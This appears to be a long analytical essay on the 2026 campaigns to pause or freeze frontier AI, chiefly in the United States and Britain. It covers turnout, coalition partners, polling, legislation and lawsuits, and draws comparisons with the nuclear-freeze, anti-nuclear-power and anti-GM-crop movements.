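The walkout at Purchase, a state university campus north of New York City, also drew dozens of students, according to News 12 Westchester's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026). The same day, Hyson (2026) reported in *SDSU students call on university system to cancel contract with OpenAI* that students in San Diego were protesting against the California State University system's three-year, $39 million contract with the company. It is unclear whether they were part of the walkout.

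Nobody seems to have counted the protesters nationally. If each of 50 sites typically drew two dozen people, about 1,200 took part. If each drew 50, the total was 2,500. The true figure could be lower, because reporters tend to go to the bigger rallies, or higher, if one of the large cities drew a much larger crowd. The protests were also held on a Tuesday afternoon, when it is hard for people with jobs to attend.

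The walkout's listed partners did not include PauseAI US, ControlAI or Stop AI. It is unclear how much PauseAI US's membership grew that autumn, or whether it came near its goal of 75 local groups. The British PauseAI group gained tens of thousands of contacts in September because it had a campaign ready for people to join. Many Americans who felt the same alarm may have signed Irreplaceable's petition instead.

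### The demand changes hands

Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* first named 18 partner organisations, and Irreplaceable later listed 22. Only a few, such as Stop the AI Race, work mainly on AI. The others include National Nurses United, the climate group Sunrise Movement, the consumer organisation Public Citizen and the Women's March. Until 2026, most people asking for a halt to frontier AI belonged to specialist groups founded for that purpose by people worried about extinction. By October, organisations with members, staff and long experience of American politics were asking for it too.

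The nurses' reasons were partly their own, and they had been campaigning against AI in hospitals well before the September warnings. During a strike in New York last winter, some carried signs that read "Ask for a real nurse" and "Pay me like one of your AI robots", as Mills Rodrigo (2026) describes in *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals*. A nurse who wants software kept away from patients and a researcher who fears superintelligence can both shout "Freeze AI", but the nurse needs a freeze on the use of AI and the researcher needs one on its development.

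Irreplaceable raises both fears. It quotes Coxon, Evan Hubinger, Amodei and Altman on the danger, then adds that AI companies are already taking people's work, destroying jobs, damaging the climate and spying on communities. The American coalition may have avoided the quarrels of February's joint march in London because one organisation wrote the message and the partners only had to endorse it.

When it launched, Irreplaceable put other concerns ahead of extinction. It lists its aims as "a say" for ordinary Americans in how AI is used, "a stake" in an economy that works for everyone, and "a slowdown" to prevent AI that threatens humanity's existence. Its *Our Plan* proposes to build support in 2026, form a coalition in 2027 and press candidates in the 2028 presidential election. A new president and Congress would then act in 2029, with binding rules in force by 1 January 2030. This timetable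 is sensible for an American law but strange for a freeze "now", since Coxon had warned that extinction could come by the end of the decade. The plan mentions a slowdown but never a freeze, so the group probably wrote it before September.

The new partners could bring many more people than the specialist groups ever had. National Nurses United alone has more than 225,000 members, according to its *NNU, nation’s largest nurses union, supports May Day actions* (2026). Even if everyone at the walkout had belonged to the union, the higher estimate of 2,500 protesters would be about 1% of its membership. The partners had lent their names but had not yet brought out their members, which unions normally do only for their own contracts.

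Progressive groups also threatened to oppose politicians in an election year. In October a group called Guardrails Action warned candidates of "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety regulation, as Gold (2026) reported in *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*. PauseAI US cannot oppose candidates because it is a charity. Safety regulation is a much weaker demand than a freeze, though, and a candidate could meet it by supporting a law like California's SB 53.

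### Partisan colouring

In 2023 the organisers of the first international PauseAI protest worried that protests might make AI safety a partisan issue. Irreplaceable's coalition makes this more likely. None of the 22 partners appears to be a conservative or religious organisation, and Irreplaceable takes donations through ActBlue, the platform that Democratic candidates use. One partner, National Nurses United, joined the May Day protests to show the Trump administration what workers could do. It wants to abolish ICE, the federal immigration enforcement agency, and another partner is called Schools Drop ICE.

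A Republican who fears superintelligence might not want to stand beside those banners. The campaign needs Republicans because the Senate can approve a treaty only by a two-thirds majority, which neither party has held alone for decades. Republican governors and attorneys general also did much to save the states' AI laws in 2025, and they might be less willing to help a cause they associate with the Women's March.

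A broader alliance was possible. The signatories of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a March statement about keeping humans in charge of AI, include the Institute for Family Studies and the Congress of Christian Leaders as well as the American Federation of Teachers, SAG-AFTRA, ControlAI and Pause AI. Signing a declaration of principles is easier than marching for a freeze, but those organisations had at least agreed to appear on the same list. Irreplaceable plans to recruit faith leaders in 2027, but by then people may already associate the cause with a particular group.

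Eastman, a conservative critic, called September's protests a "manufactured" panic and drew attention to the T-shirts and marching robots. Organisers planned the protests and somebody paid for the T-shirts, as at most demonstrations. But only about two dozen people came, and anyone manufacturing a crowd would presumably have gathered more. The charge fits Irreplaceable slightly better, because experienced organisers designed it as a national movement before it had many members. Even so, they hardly invented the worry, since employees of AI companies were writing in the same month that AI might kill everyone.

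Fight for the Future, on the left, had already warned against trusting the AI companies. A left-wing coalition that quotes Amodei and Altman to support its case is relying on people it would not trust to write the rules.

### The model of 1982

Irreplaceable took its slogan and much of its hope from the campaign to freeze nuclear weapons. *Freeze AI!* (Lovely, 2026) argues for copying that campaign. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, a defence analyst and doctoral student at MIT, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Earlier campaigns had used technical arguments to oppose particular missiles. Forsberg thought most people would support a simpler proposal that applied to both sides.

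Local activists put the idea to voters in three districts of western Massachusetts that year. It won 59% of the vote in places that Ronald Reagan carried. Similar measures then passed almost everywhere they were on the ballot, in votes that covered about a third of the American electorate. On 12 June 1982 around a million people filled New York's Central Park. The campaigners came from the anti-war left but deliberately looked for support elsewhere, and found it among retired admirals, supporters of a balanced budget and, most importantly in one historian's view, the Catholic bishops.

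By that standard, the AI freeze still lacks support comparable to the bishops' backing of the nuclear freeze. Forsberg also considered it essential that both sides freeze together, whereas the October walkout called for a national freeze, which would stop American companies and leave Chinese ones free to continue. Campaigners who called a march for an AI treaty on 14 November, in several cities including Paris, could answer that objection, as could PauseAI US, which taught volunteers to argue for a deal with China. Irreplaceable's slogan is easier to chant than a call for an international agreement, but harder to defend when people ask about China.

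Rothman (2026) attacked the comparison from the right in *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, after Semafor reported on a new campaign modelled on that movement. The piece quotes the columnist Charles Krauthammer, who called the nuclear freeze "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity". Opponents argued in the 1980s that a freeze would leave the Soviet Union with missiles in Europe that the West could not yet match. That objection applies fully to an AI freeze in one country, but it is weaker against a mutual freeze because American companies are ahead and would stay ahead.

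The nuclear freeze campaign did not win a freeze either. Irreplaceable says that a million people marched and "Washington and Moscow stepped back from the brink", but both governments went on building weapons, and Reagan was re-elected by a landslide in 1984. In 1987 he and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to scrap a whole class of missiles, which in one respect went further than a freeze. Public pressure probably made Reagan keener to negotiate, but so did Gorbachev's arrival. Campaigners who expect AI to cause extinction within ten years may not be able to wait five years for a similar result.

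### Votes on data centres

On 3 November, American voters sided against the AI industry in nearly all the local ballot measures to restrict data centres, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026). CNBC counted 41 such measures in ten states. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (November 2026). Opponents complained mainly about electricity bills, water and air pollution.

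Pause campaigners should be careful about claiming these votes as support for a pause. In the early 1980s people voted on the nuclear freeze itself, but these votes were about whether to allow a large industrial building nearby. Someone who uses a chatbot every day and hopes for a better one next year could still vote against the building, and someone terrified of superintelligence might vote for it because the town needs the taxes.

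The votes also do little to slow AI. A company that cannot build a data centre in one county can try another county or country. Even if all training paused, demand for data centres would remain high because existing models run in them. If restrictions spread to whole states, computing power might become scarcer and more expensive, and developers might train their largest models somewhat later. But developers would choose which work to cut, and they might cut popular products before the research that worries campaigners.

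The results show that ordinary voters can beat very rich companies when the question is local and the cost appears on a monthly bill. Irreplaceable's plan starts from anger over data centres and bills. As with PauseAI France's campaign about jobs, it is unclear how many people who start with these concerns go on to the larger worry about AI.

### Congress and the courts

On 3 September, before that month's warnings, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced legislation to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause the development of advanced AI. Sanders called it irresponsible to let AI companies make their products even more advanced. Coxon resigned five days later, and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, urged people to read what Coxon had written. Murphy said the companies were in a "blind race to build a death machine first"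 and that the problem was easy to solve.

De Simone found in 2024 that congressional staff were only occasionally open to a pause, so a bill proposing one is progress. But its two lead sponsors come from the left of Congress, and they introduced it while Republicans controlled both chambers. Even Josh Hawley's milder testing bill had stalled in committee, and a more ambitious bill without a Republican sponsor would need a very large shift in congressional opinion to pass.

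Some campaigners went to court instead, because a judge can issue an order without Congress's permission. On 12 November a coalition of nonprofits sued five companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and asked for a freeze on developing advanced systems, according to Common Dreams' *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026). The nonprofits accuse the companies of spreading the means to make bioweapons and carry out cyberattacks. American courts usually require plaintiffs to show a concrete injury that has happened or is about to happen, which is hard to do for a possible future catastrophe. Cyberattacks are a better basis for the suit than extinction because some have already occurred.

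### From "hoax" to "guardrails"

On 14 September, the day Altman wrote about losing control, President Donald Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'...* (September 2026). Three weeks later he announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'...* (October 2026).

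In early November Trump said, "I don't mind guardrails," as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, November 2026, *Trump says AI risks can be managed...*). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, November 2026, *Trump warns against robust regulations...*).

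This is a real change of tone, since talk of a guardrail implies that the danger is not a hoax, but it is much less of a change in policy. A guardrail that is not robust regulation could be a voluntary promise of the kind the companies have been making since 2023. There is no sign that protesters influenced him. He put an intelligence chief in charge of the task force, which suggests that he acted out of concern for national security.

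In October the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation of possible violations of consumer protection law, and it reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents (CBS News, October 2026, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The investigation began in the summer, so the September warnings did not cause it. It could lead to penalties or changes in products, but consumer law gives the commission no obvious way to stop a company from training a larger model.

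### Beside Britain

| Measure | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Turnout | "Hundreds" or 1,000 in London on 21 November; hundreds more on 5 December | About two dozen to several dozen at each of the sites reporters described, out of 50 on 20 October |
| Membership | Tens of thousands joined PauseAI UK's campaign | PauseAI US's growth unclear; one partner in the walkout has more than 225,000 members |
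| Politicians' backing | More than 70 MPs and peers for a bill to ban superintelligence | A bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI, led by Sanders and Casar |
| Policy | The prime minister seeks a G20 agreement; no AI law | A federal task force; the president opposes robust regulation; local limits on data centres |

The United States has about five times as many people as Britain, so it would have needed 5,000 protesters on one day to match PauseAI's own figure for its November march proportionally. If only 600 people marched in London, the American equivalent would be 3,000, still more than the higher estimate for the walkout. Geography explains some of the gap, because someone in Leeds can travel to Downing Street and back in a day, while someone in Denver has to rely on a local rally. Fifty small protests also reach more local newspapers and members of Congress than one large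 march.

The membership figures measure different things. PauseAI UK's new contacts chose to support a campaign about extinction, if only by filling in a form, whereas members of National Nurses United joined a union and may not know that it has a position on frontier AI. Britain probably has more committed supporters, and the United States more people whom an organiser could in principle call on.

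The American sponsors asked for more than Alex Sobel did in Britain. They proposed a temporary pause on advanced AI, which is closer to PauseAI's demand than his bill on superintelligence. The British campaign had broader support among politicians, with signatures from several parties on its letter after ControlAI had held meetings for almost two years.

Neither government has limited the training of any model. Andy Burnham went furthest in public, but he set out his guardrails eleven days after Trump rejected robust regulation. Most of the companies that a G20 agreement would have to bind are also American.

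## What campaigns against nuclear power and genetically modified crops showed

In 1988 France got about 70% of its electricity from nuclear reactors, while Denmark and Italy got none. All three governments had planned to build reactors in the 1970s, and all three had faced protesters who made much the same arguments and wore the same badge, a laughing sun. Rich countries differed just as sharply over genetically modified crops. In 2018 American farmers grew them on more than 70 million hectares and European farmers on about 0.1 million. A protest movement's success clearly depends a great deal on the country, but researchers disagree about which national features matter.

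### Open and closed, strong and weak

In *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986), Herbert Kitschelt compared the movements against nuclear power in France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany. The movements faced similar alliances of industry and officials, so he looked to each country's political opportunity structure to explain how they differed. This term refers to the features of a political system that make it easier or harder for a movement to be heard and to win.

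*Political Process Approach* (Honda, 1997) classes a political system as open if it has many parties and groups that voice demands, a legislature independent of the government, interest groups that compete freely, and workable ways of building a coalition behind a new policy. It classes a state's capacity to carry out policy as strong if the administration is centralised, the state controls much of the economy, and judges have little independence from the government.

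| Country | Access | Capacity | Expected tactics | Expected policy change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Open | Strong | Official channels | Much |
| United States | Open | Weak | Official channels | Little |
| France | Closed | Strong | Confrontation | Little |
| West Germany | Closed | Weak | Confrontation | Little |

People who can get officials to listen have less reason to occupy a building site. If the state is also strong, as in Sweden, it can carry out what they persuade it to do. French protesters faced an equally strong state but could not influence its decisions. Kitschelt also expected movements in political systems closed to outside influence to try to change the system itself, for instance by founding green parties.

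"Little" policy change can mean that a weak state fails to carry out a reform protesters want, or that it fails to finish the reactors they oppose. This ambiguity may be why Meyer (2004), in *Protest and Political Opportunities*, summarises the theory as predicting more change in weak states, the opposite of Honda's version. Opponents of nuclear power could win through deadlock, but a treaty to pause AI requires states that can act.

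Kitschelt considered a rival explanation, that governments protect nuclear power when their country has no strong oil companies. This fits France and the United States, but not West Germany and Sweden, which had weak energy industries and still retreated from nuclear power. He also noted that student protests in the late 1960s had been more militant in France and West Germany than in the United States and Sweden, so the pattern was older than the dispute over reactors.

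### Testing the theory

Researchers disagree about which countries count as open or closed. Kolb, in *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, tested the theory in 18 countries and put Germany among the most open and Sweden among the more closed, the reverse of Kitschelt's classification. Kolb counts federalism and strong courts as openings for protesters, while Kitschelt treats decentralised government and independent judges as limits on the state's capacity. *The Nuclear Power Controversy in Western Europe* also credits the courts and the federal system with helping German opponents delay reactors. All three accounts treat these institutions as important in Germany, but a theory is hard to refute if researchers can call the same country open or closed.

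Courts may have affected nuclear power mostly by delaying reactors. Kitschelt pointed out that no appeals court in West Germany or the United States had permanently revoked a reactor's licence.

Kolb measured success as the share of a country's planned or existing reactors that it cancelled or shut down before the 1986 Chernobyl accident. Disagreement among leading politicians predicted success best, and hostile public opinion also helped. The strength of the protests did not predict success on its own. Openness made no significant difference across all 18 countries, but it did when Kolb excluded Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg and Norway, where protesters only had to prevent a first reactor.

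Those four governments had spent little on nuclear power, so they could abandon it without losing much money. A government that had already paid for several reactors was more committed, so opponents had to obstruct the programme through courts, regional governments or referendums. This explanation is plausible, but 18 countries are too few to separate causes that tend to occur together. Kolb also had to judge how divided each country's politicians were, which is harder to measure than the number of reactors.

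The German case shows how protest and political division can combine to halt reactor licensing. In late October 1976 police sealed off a site at Brokdorf, near Hamburg, so that builders could bring in equipment overnight. Thousands of demonstrators arrived two weeks later and fought the police. The two governing parties began to split over nuclear power, and between July 1977 and July 1982 Germany issued no construction licences for reactors. A protester died in similar clashes at Malville in France in 1977, but French politicians were less divided and the government built its reactors anyway.

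In *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue*, Koopmans and Duyvendak used Chernobyl to test whether a shock produces protest by itself. They counted protests reported in one national newspaper in each of four countries. Protest surged in Germany, rose somewhat in Switzerland and hardly changed in France or the Netherlands. Nobody picked the lettuces on the German side of the Rhine, while French officials declared very similar lettuces across the river harmless.

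When the Chernobyl accident happened, Germans already had an anti-nuclear campaign to join. Less than a month earlier, 80,000 people had demonstrated against a planned nuclear reprocessing plant in Bavaria, which the main opposition party also opposed. In the Netherlands, the government faced an election and quickly postponed its decision on new reactors, which left protesters without a target.

Campaigns seem to attract the most protesters when they partly succeed. From 1975 to 1989, protests drew about 26,000 participants per million people in Germany and 24,000 in Switzerland, which built most but not all of the nuclear power they had planned. The figure was 15,000 in the Netherlands, which built almost none of its planned expansion, and 9,000 in France, which built all of it. Research on American cities in the late 1960s had similarly found that riots were most likely in cities that were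 open to residents' demands in some ways and closed in others.

Koopmans and Duyvendak also argue that public opinion turned against nuclear power after campaigns succeeded, rather than before. In France, opponents narrowly outnumbered supporters in 1978 but no longer did in 1987, after the government had pressed ahead. In Denmark and Italy, opinion turned heavily against nuclear power. But the 1987 survey came after Chernobyl, and Italians did not vote against nuclear power in a referendum until that November, so Italian opinion probably turned before the campaign succeeded. Kolb reports that the Danish prime minister shelved plans for nuclear power in 1976 after learning from polls how unpopular they were.

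Protesters may also get credit for stopping reactors that would have failed anyway. Britain's nuclear programme shrank mainly because of the industry's own problems, since the British protest movement was very weak. *The origins of the protest movement against nuclear power* (2001) argues that American protest began after changes in financial and energy markets had already put the industry into decline. Mass opposition is also not enough to stop a government that is determined to build reactors. *The Conflict over Nuclear Energy* concludes that neither a hostile public nor large protests are sufficient to change policy.

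Other critics object to the concept itself. Honda considers Kitschelt's version too rigid, because institutions that hardly change cannot explain why a movement grows and shrinks within one country. Later researchers therefore added allies, party rivalries and the habits of the police, and Goldstone (2004), in *More social movements or fewer?*, also wanted to include opponents and the wider public. These additions risk making the concept cover everything, and Meyer quotes a warning that it could become "a sponge that soaks up every aspect of the social movement environment".

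### How Europe stopped approving modified crops

Few Europeans thought about genetically modified crops before 1996. That March, after years of assurances that beef was safe, the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE, or mad cow disease. Modified crops began arriving from America the same year, and in February 1997 scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. Newspapers became much more hostile to modified crops, although neither BSE nor Dolly had anything to do with them. Between 1996 and 1999 opposition rose from 46% to 65% in France, from 33% to 51% in Britain and from 51% to 81% in Greece.

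A company that wanted to sell a new modified crop applied in one EU country. If other governments objected, the decision moved to the European level. In January 1997 the European Commission approved a modified maize that most governments had opposed. Austria and Luxembourg banned it within weeks under a clause that allowed temporary national bans.

In March 1998 the British supermarket chain Iceland announced that it would remove genetically modified ingredients from its own products, and larger European chains had followed by spring 1999. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing. The EU approved no new modified crop from late 1998 until May 2004, although no law imposed a moratorium.

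American campaigners had far less leverage. In 1992 the Food and Drug Administration decided that most modified foods needed neither special approval nor a label, so shoppers could not tell which products to refuse. Farmers adopted the crops quickly and became a source of political support for them. Opponents did best when they won over large buyers. Monsanto, the leading seed company, stopped selling a modified potato in 2001 after McDonald's and other companies turned it down, and shelved modified wheat in 2004 when foreign customers threatened to buy elsewhere.

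Food scares explain when opposition to genetically modified crops rose in Europe better than they explain where it was strongest. BSE mainly affected Britain, yet opposition was much higher in Greece. Supermarkets were influential because they could cheaply drop genetically modified ingredients, which gave shoppers no obvious benefit. But they acted after the first national bans, so they strengthened opposition that already existed.

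Some Americans suspected that Europe was protecting its farmers, who did have less to lose from a moratorium than American exporters. But Europe kept importing huge amounts of modified soya as animal feed, which protectionists would presumably have stopped. European regulators had not always been more cautious either, since the United States was stricter about many hazards from the 1960s to the mid-1980s.

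National governments' votes best explain how public hostility to genetically modified crops halted approvals in Europe. A few determined governments could make approvals politically impossible, so campaigners did not have to persuade all of Europe. By the end of 1998, Greens sat in the French and German cabinets. American states had no comparable power over federal approvals. The European votes would still have achieved little without hostile voters, and supermarkets made it easier for governments to keep refusing approvals.

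The campaign against genetically modified crops showed that a movement can stop a technology even when its case about health is weak. Scientific reviews have generally found approved modified crops as safe to eat as ordinary ones.

### Lessons for AI campaigners

The 2023 study that applied the crop case to AI examined whether AI protests could bring about a pause led by the United States within about five years. The researcher focused on the United States because its control of the chip supply might allow it to impose a pause alone. The researcher, who had taken part in AI protests, spent 70 to 80 hours on the history of modified crops and surveyed six historians, but spent only about ten hours drawing lessons for AI.

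The study concluded that such a pause was possible but difficult. The public was already worried, but the movement's lack of political allies outweighed the reasons for optimism. The study also predicted that companies would leave any American state that restricted training on its own.

The paper emphasised trigger events, which are shocking, widely reported incidents that make people notice a problem. A trigger need not be a disaster. The cloning of Dolly the sheep was one, and it harmed nobody. The paper suggested that a strike by AI safety researchers could be another. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 came fairly close to that, and PauseAI UK gained tens of thousands of contacts within days.

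The study advised campaigners to talk less about probabilities of extinction and more about injustice, such as a few executives making such a large decision for everybody. It recommended artists as allies because they had their own grievance against AI companies, but expressed doubt about allying with groups that campaign against algorithmic discrimination, because several of them dismissed the fear of extinction. It advised against sabotaging the chip supply but described disrupting prominent AI events as worth considering.

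Biotechnology companies spent more than $140 million on lobbying in the United States between 1998 and 2003. According to the study, AI companies were probably not spending at that rate, which was a reason for optimism. That reason has since disappeared, because in 2025 a single political fund backed by AI investors started with more than $100 million.

### Does protest change minds?

Madestam and colleagues (2013), in *Do Political Protests Matter?*, used rain to estimate the effect of protests, because rain keeps some people away from a rally without changing what they believe. They compared places where it rained on 15 April 2009, the day of the first nationwide rallies by the conservative Tea Party movement, with places where it stayed dry. Dry places had bigger rallies and, the next year, more Republican votes, and their members of Congress then voted more conservatively. Each additional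 protester brought the Republicans well over one more vote.

In *Agenda Seeding*, Wasow (2020) studied Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. Nonviolent protests raised the Democratic share of the presidential vote in nearby counties by 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points. Violent protests probably moved white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9 points in 1968. Supporters of this movement had a major party to vote for, which campaigners for an AI pause do not have.

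For *Demonstrating Power* (2017), Wouters and Walgrave showed Belgian politicians television reports of a protest, edited to vary the crowd and its behaviour. Politicians moved furthest towards the protesters when the crowd was large and its members agreed with one another. The politicians reported only what they intended to do, but the finding about agreement suggests that mixed marches, like the one in London in February 2026, may be less persuasive.

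Radical groups seem to reduce support for themselves but increase it for moderate groups in the same movement. In *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff ran six experiments and found that people were less willing to support a movement that blocked roads or damaged property. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) ran two online experiments on animal rights and climate change, with 2,772 participants. Support for a moderate group rose when participants were also told about a group with radical tactics, but radical demands did not have this effect.

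The effect outside experiments looks small. YouGov questioned about 1,400 people in Britain before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25 motorway in November 2022. Support for the moderate group Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and it tended to rise more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. The survey had no comparison group of people who had missed the news, so something else that week may have contributed to the rise.

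*Explaining the joke pausing is the way*, an essay in defence of PauseAI, argues that a tactic people dislike can still work, because people who complain about the method often endorse the cause at the same time. PauseAI nonetheless avoids disruption. Moderate groups can benefit from other groups' disruption only if people can tell the groups apart, and many outsiders confuse PauseAI US with Stop AI.

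Nobody seems to have run an experiment on the effect of an AI protest. The closest research tests messages about AI risk. In work by the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, people who saw media coverage of extinction risk became more supportive of a pause. But *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while extinction came last in every demographic group.

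These findings are compatible, since people can agree with an argument without taking part in a campaign. The second test also took place before large numbers of AI company employees began warning about extinction, and PauseAI UK's new supporters joined because of those warnings.

### Where the comparisons fail

Modified food was hardly cheaper or better than ordinary food, so shoppers gave up almost nothing by refusing it. AI users would have to give up something they want. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,041 British adults of working age, in which those who used generative AI became more positive about it and no more worried about their own prospects. Even a successful boycott might not stop the training of AI models, because investors have paid for much of it in the hope of future profits.

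A company that wanted to build a nuclear reactor needed a site, a licence and usually a river or coast, and people nearby could object to each. Data centres also face local opposition, as American voters showed in November 2026, but a developer that loses one site can train its model at another and still sell it everywhere. When Italy's privacy regulator forced ChatGPT offline there in 2023, downloads of software that disguises a user's location rose by 400%.

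National victories also achieved more for these earlier movements than they would for AI campaigners. A country that banned modified maize kept it out of its own fields, so European campaigners could count a ban as a success even while American farmers planted millions of hectares. Danish opponents of nuclear power faced a difficulty closer to that of AI campaigners. They kept reactors out of Denmark, but Sweden ran two at Barsebäck, about 20 kilometres across the water from Copenhagen, and did not close the last one until 2005.

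## Why the same demand fares differently from country to country

PauseAI's national groups ask for the same treaty in much the same words, and since September 2026 all of them have been able to quote the same warnings from inside the AI industry, but the response has varied widely. That autumn, between several hundred and 1,000 people marched with PauseAI in London, about 90 rallied in Berlin, and the American rallies that reporters described mostly drew a few dozen. More than 70 British parliamentarians asked for a ban on superintelligence, while ControlAI's German page listed one supporter. The differences might be due to public opinion, political institutions, economic interests, party politics, competing complaints about AI, or the ability and luck of a few organisers.

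Turnout and policy need separate explanations, because a government can ignore a large march or change its mind without one.

### Public opinion

Campaigns to pause AI do not necessarily do best where most people want a pause. Nervousness is the easiest attitude to compare across countries, because the polling company Ipsos asked people in 32 of them whether products and services that use AI make them nervous. Ipsos' *The British reserve* (2026) reports that 62% of Britons said yes, against an average of 50%. Such products excited 29% of Britons, down eight points from a year earlier, against an average of 51%. Ipsos puts Britain in an anxious English-speaking group with the United States, Canada, Ireland, Australia and New Zealand. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which draws on several international surveys, finds Europeans and North Americans more sceptical than people in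 Southeast Asia, who are also the most confident that their own governments can regulate AI.

Differences in public anxiety about AI fit the contrast between London and Berlin fairly well, but they don't explain the contrast between London and San Francisco, since Ipsos counts Americans among the anxious too. Nervousness about AI products also differs from fear of extinction. Three-quarters of Britons told Ipsos that they would not use an AI's output without checking it, but expecting a chatbot to make mistakes is no particular reason to want a treaty.

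American pollsters have asked separately about worry, regulation and a pause, and the answers differ widely. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. When asked which concerned them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own, the danger PauseAI talks about most. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five American surveys and found more pessimists than optimists in all of them, though the margin depended on the wording. Pew offered a middle answer, which 37% chose, while 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned.

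Support for regulation is higher still. Quinnipiac found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, found that majorities in both parties preferred mandatory standards to deregulation and that 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that 65% think the government has done too little to regulate AI.

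Support for a pause in American polls ranges from under a third to over two-thirds. When Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of development, 30% of people wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that just under two-thirds of American adults favoured an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. In a Data for Progress poll that Common Dreams reported in September, more than two-thirds of over 1,300 likely voters backed Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar's plan to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

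The most likely reason for the gap is that many people who accept a pause would prefer a slowdown if offered one. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll from the same month, also found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for a pause and Data for Progress works for progressive causes, so they may have chosen favourable wording. That would not make their results false, since they record what people say when a pause is the proposal put to them.

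American polls differ by more than 35 points, which makes comparisons with other countries very unreliable. In the earlier French survey by CeSIA, 42% wanted a sharp slowdown or a temporary pause. In Quinnipiac's American poll, a combined 77% chose "stop" or "slow down", but the two surveys offered different choices and Quinnipiac asked after the September warnings. A proper comparison would require asking people in all these countries the same question about a pause, with the same answer choices, in the same week.

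The polls agree that few people anywhere want AI to go faster. Eight per cent of the French wanted to speed it up. In an AP-NORC Center survey of 2,140 adults, 8% of Americans thought AI was developing too slowly and 64% too fast (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Campaigners in every country can draw on public opinion, but it can't explain why some have achieved more with it than others.

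### Access to lawmakers

A campaign that relies on letters from constituents should do best where each politician has few constituents and can do something useful once convinced. The lower or only chambers of the five legislatures differ a lot in both respects.

| Chamber | People per member, roughly | Who can introduce a bill |
|---|---|---|
| British House of Commons | 105,000 | Any MP, though most such bills run out of time |
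| French National Assembly | 120,000 | Any deputy |
| German Bundestag | 130,000 | The government, the upper house, a parliamentary group or 5% of members |
| European Parliament | 625,000 | Nobody, because the European Commission proposes most EU laws |
| US House of Representatives | 780,000 | Any member |

Twenty people who write to their representative are about one in 5,000 of a British MP's constituents but one in 39,000 of a US House member's, and the House member's office has many more letters to read.

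A single British MP can also make a cause visible by introducing a bill. Alex Sobel could introduce one to ban superintelligence without the backing of other MPs. A sympathetic member of the Bundestag would need the support of a parliamentary group or 31 colleagues to introduce the same bill, and a member of the European Parliament can only urge the Commission to propose it. Citizens can do the same, but they need a million signatures from at least seven countries, and PauseAI's campaign on the India summit collected thousands. Even if they reach a million, the Commission only has to answer.

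Campaigners can easily win support from British backbenchers, but a government with a large majority can block almost anything those backbenchers want. A convinced prime minister, however, can change policy quickly. One would therefore expect Britain to produce many endorsements and no law until the prime minister changes course, and that is what happened. Labour ignored its promise of an AI bill for more than two years while ControlAI's list of supporters grew. Andy Burnham then made AI the theme of his G20 presidency, which he could do without anyone's permission.

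The American system offers many more ways to propose a law and many more ways to block one. Campaigners can try Congress, fifty state legislatures and, in about half the states, a public vote. California's legislature passed SB 1047, but the governor vetoed it. A national pause would need the support of the House, in practice 60 of 100 senators, and the president. These obstacles also help anyone trying to prevent a law, which is partly why AI companies failed to get Congress to override state AI rules in 2025. The system therefore suits a campaign to defend existing safeguards much better than one for a halt.

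France fits this explanation poorly. Any deputy there can propose a law, and each represents about as few people as a British MP does, but there is no sign of a French bill like Sobel's. PauseAI France put its effort into mayors and a campaign about jobs instead, so perhaps nobody has asked enough deputies.

Political institutions have also been a poor guide to tactics. Kitschelt's theory, developed from the campaigns against nuclear power, would predict confrontation in France and Germany and lobbying in the United States. Instead, German volunteers collected professors' signatures, French volunteers asked candidates for pledges, and protesters in San Francisco chained up a company's doors. PauseAI's code of conduct explains much of this, because it forbids lawbreaking in every country. Size matters too, because thirty people cannot occupy a reactor site the way thousands can.

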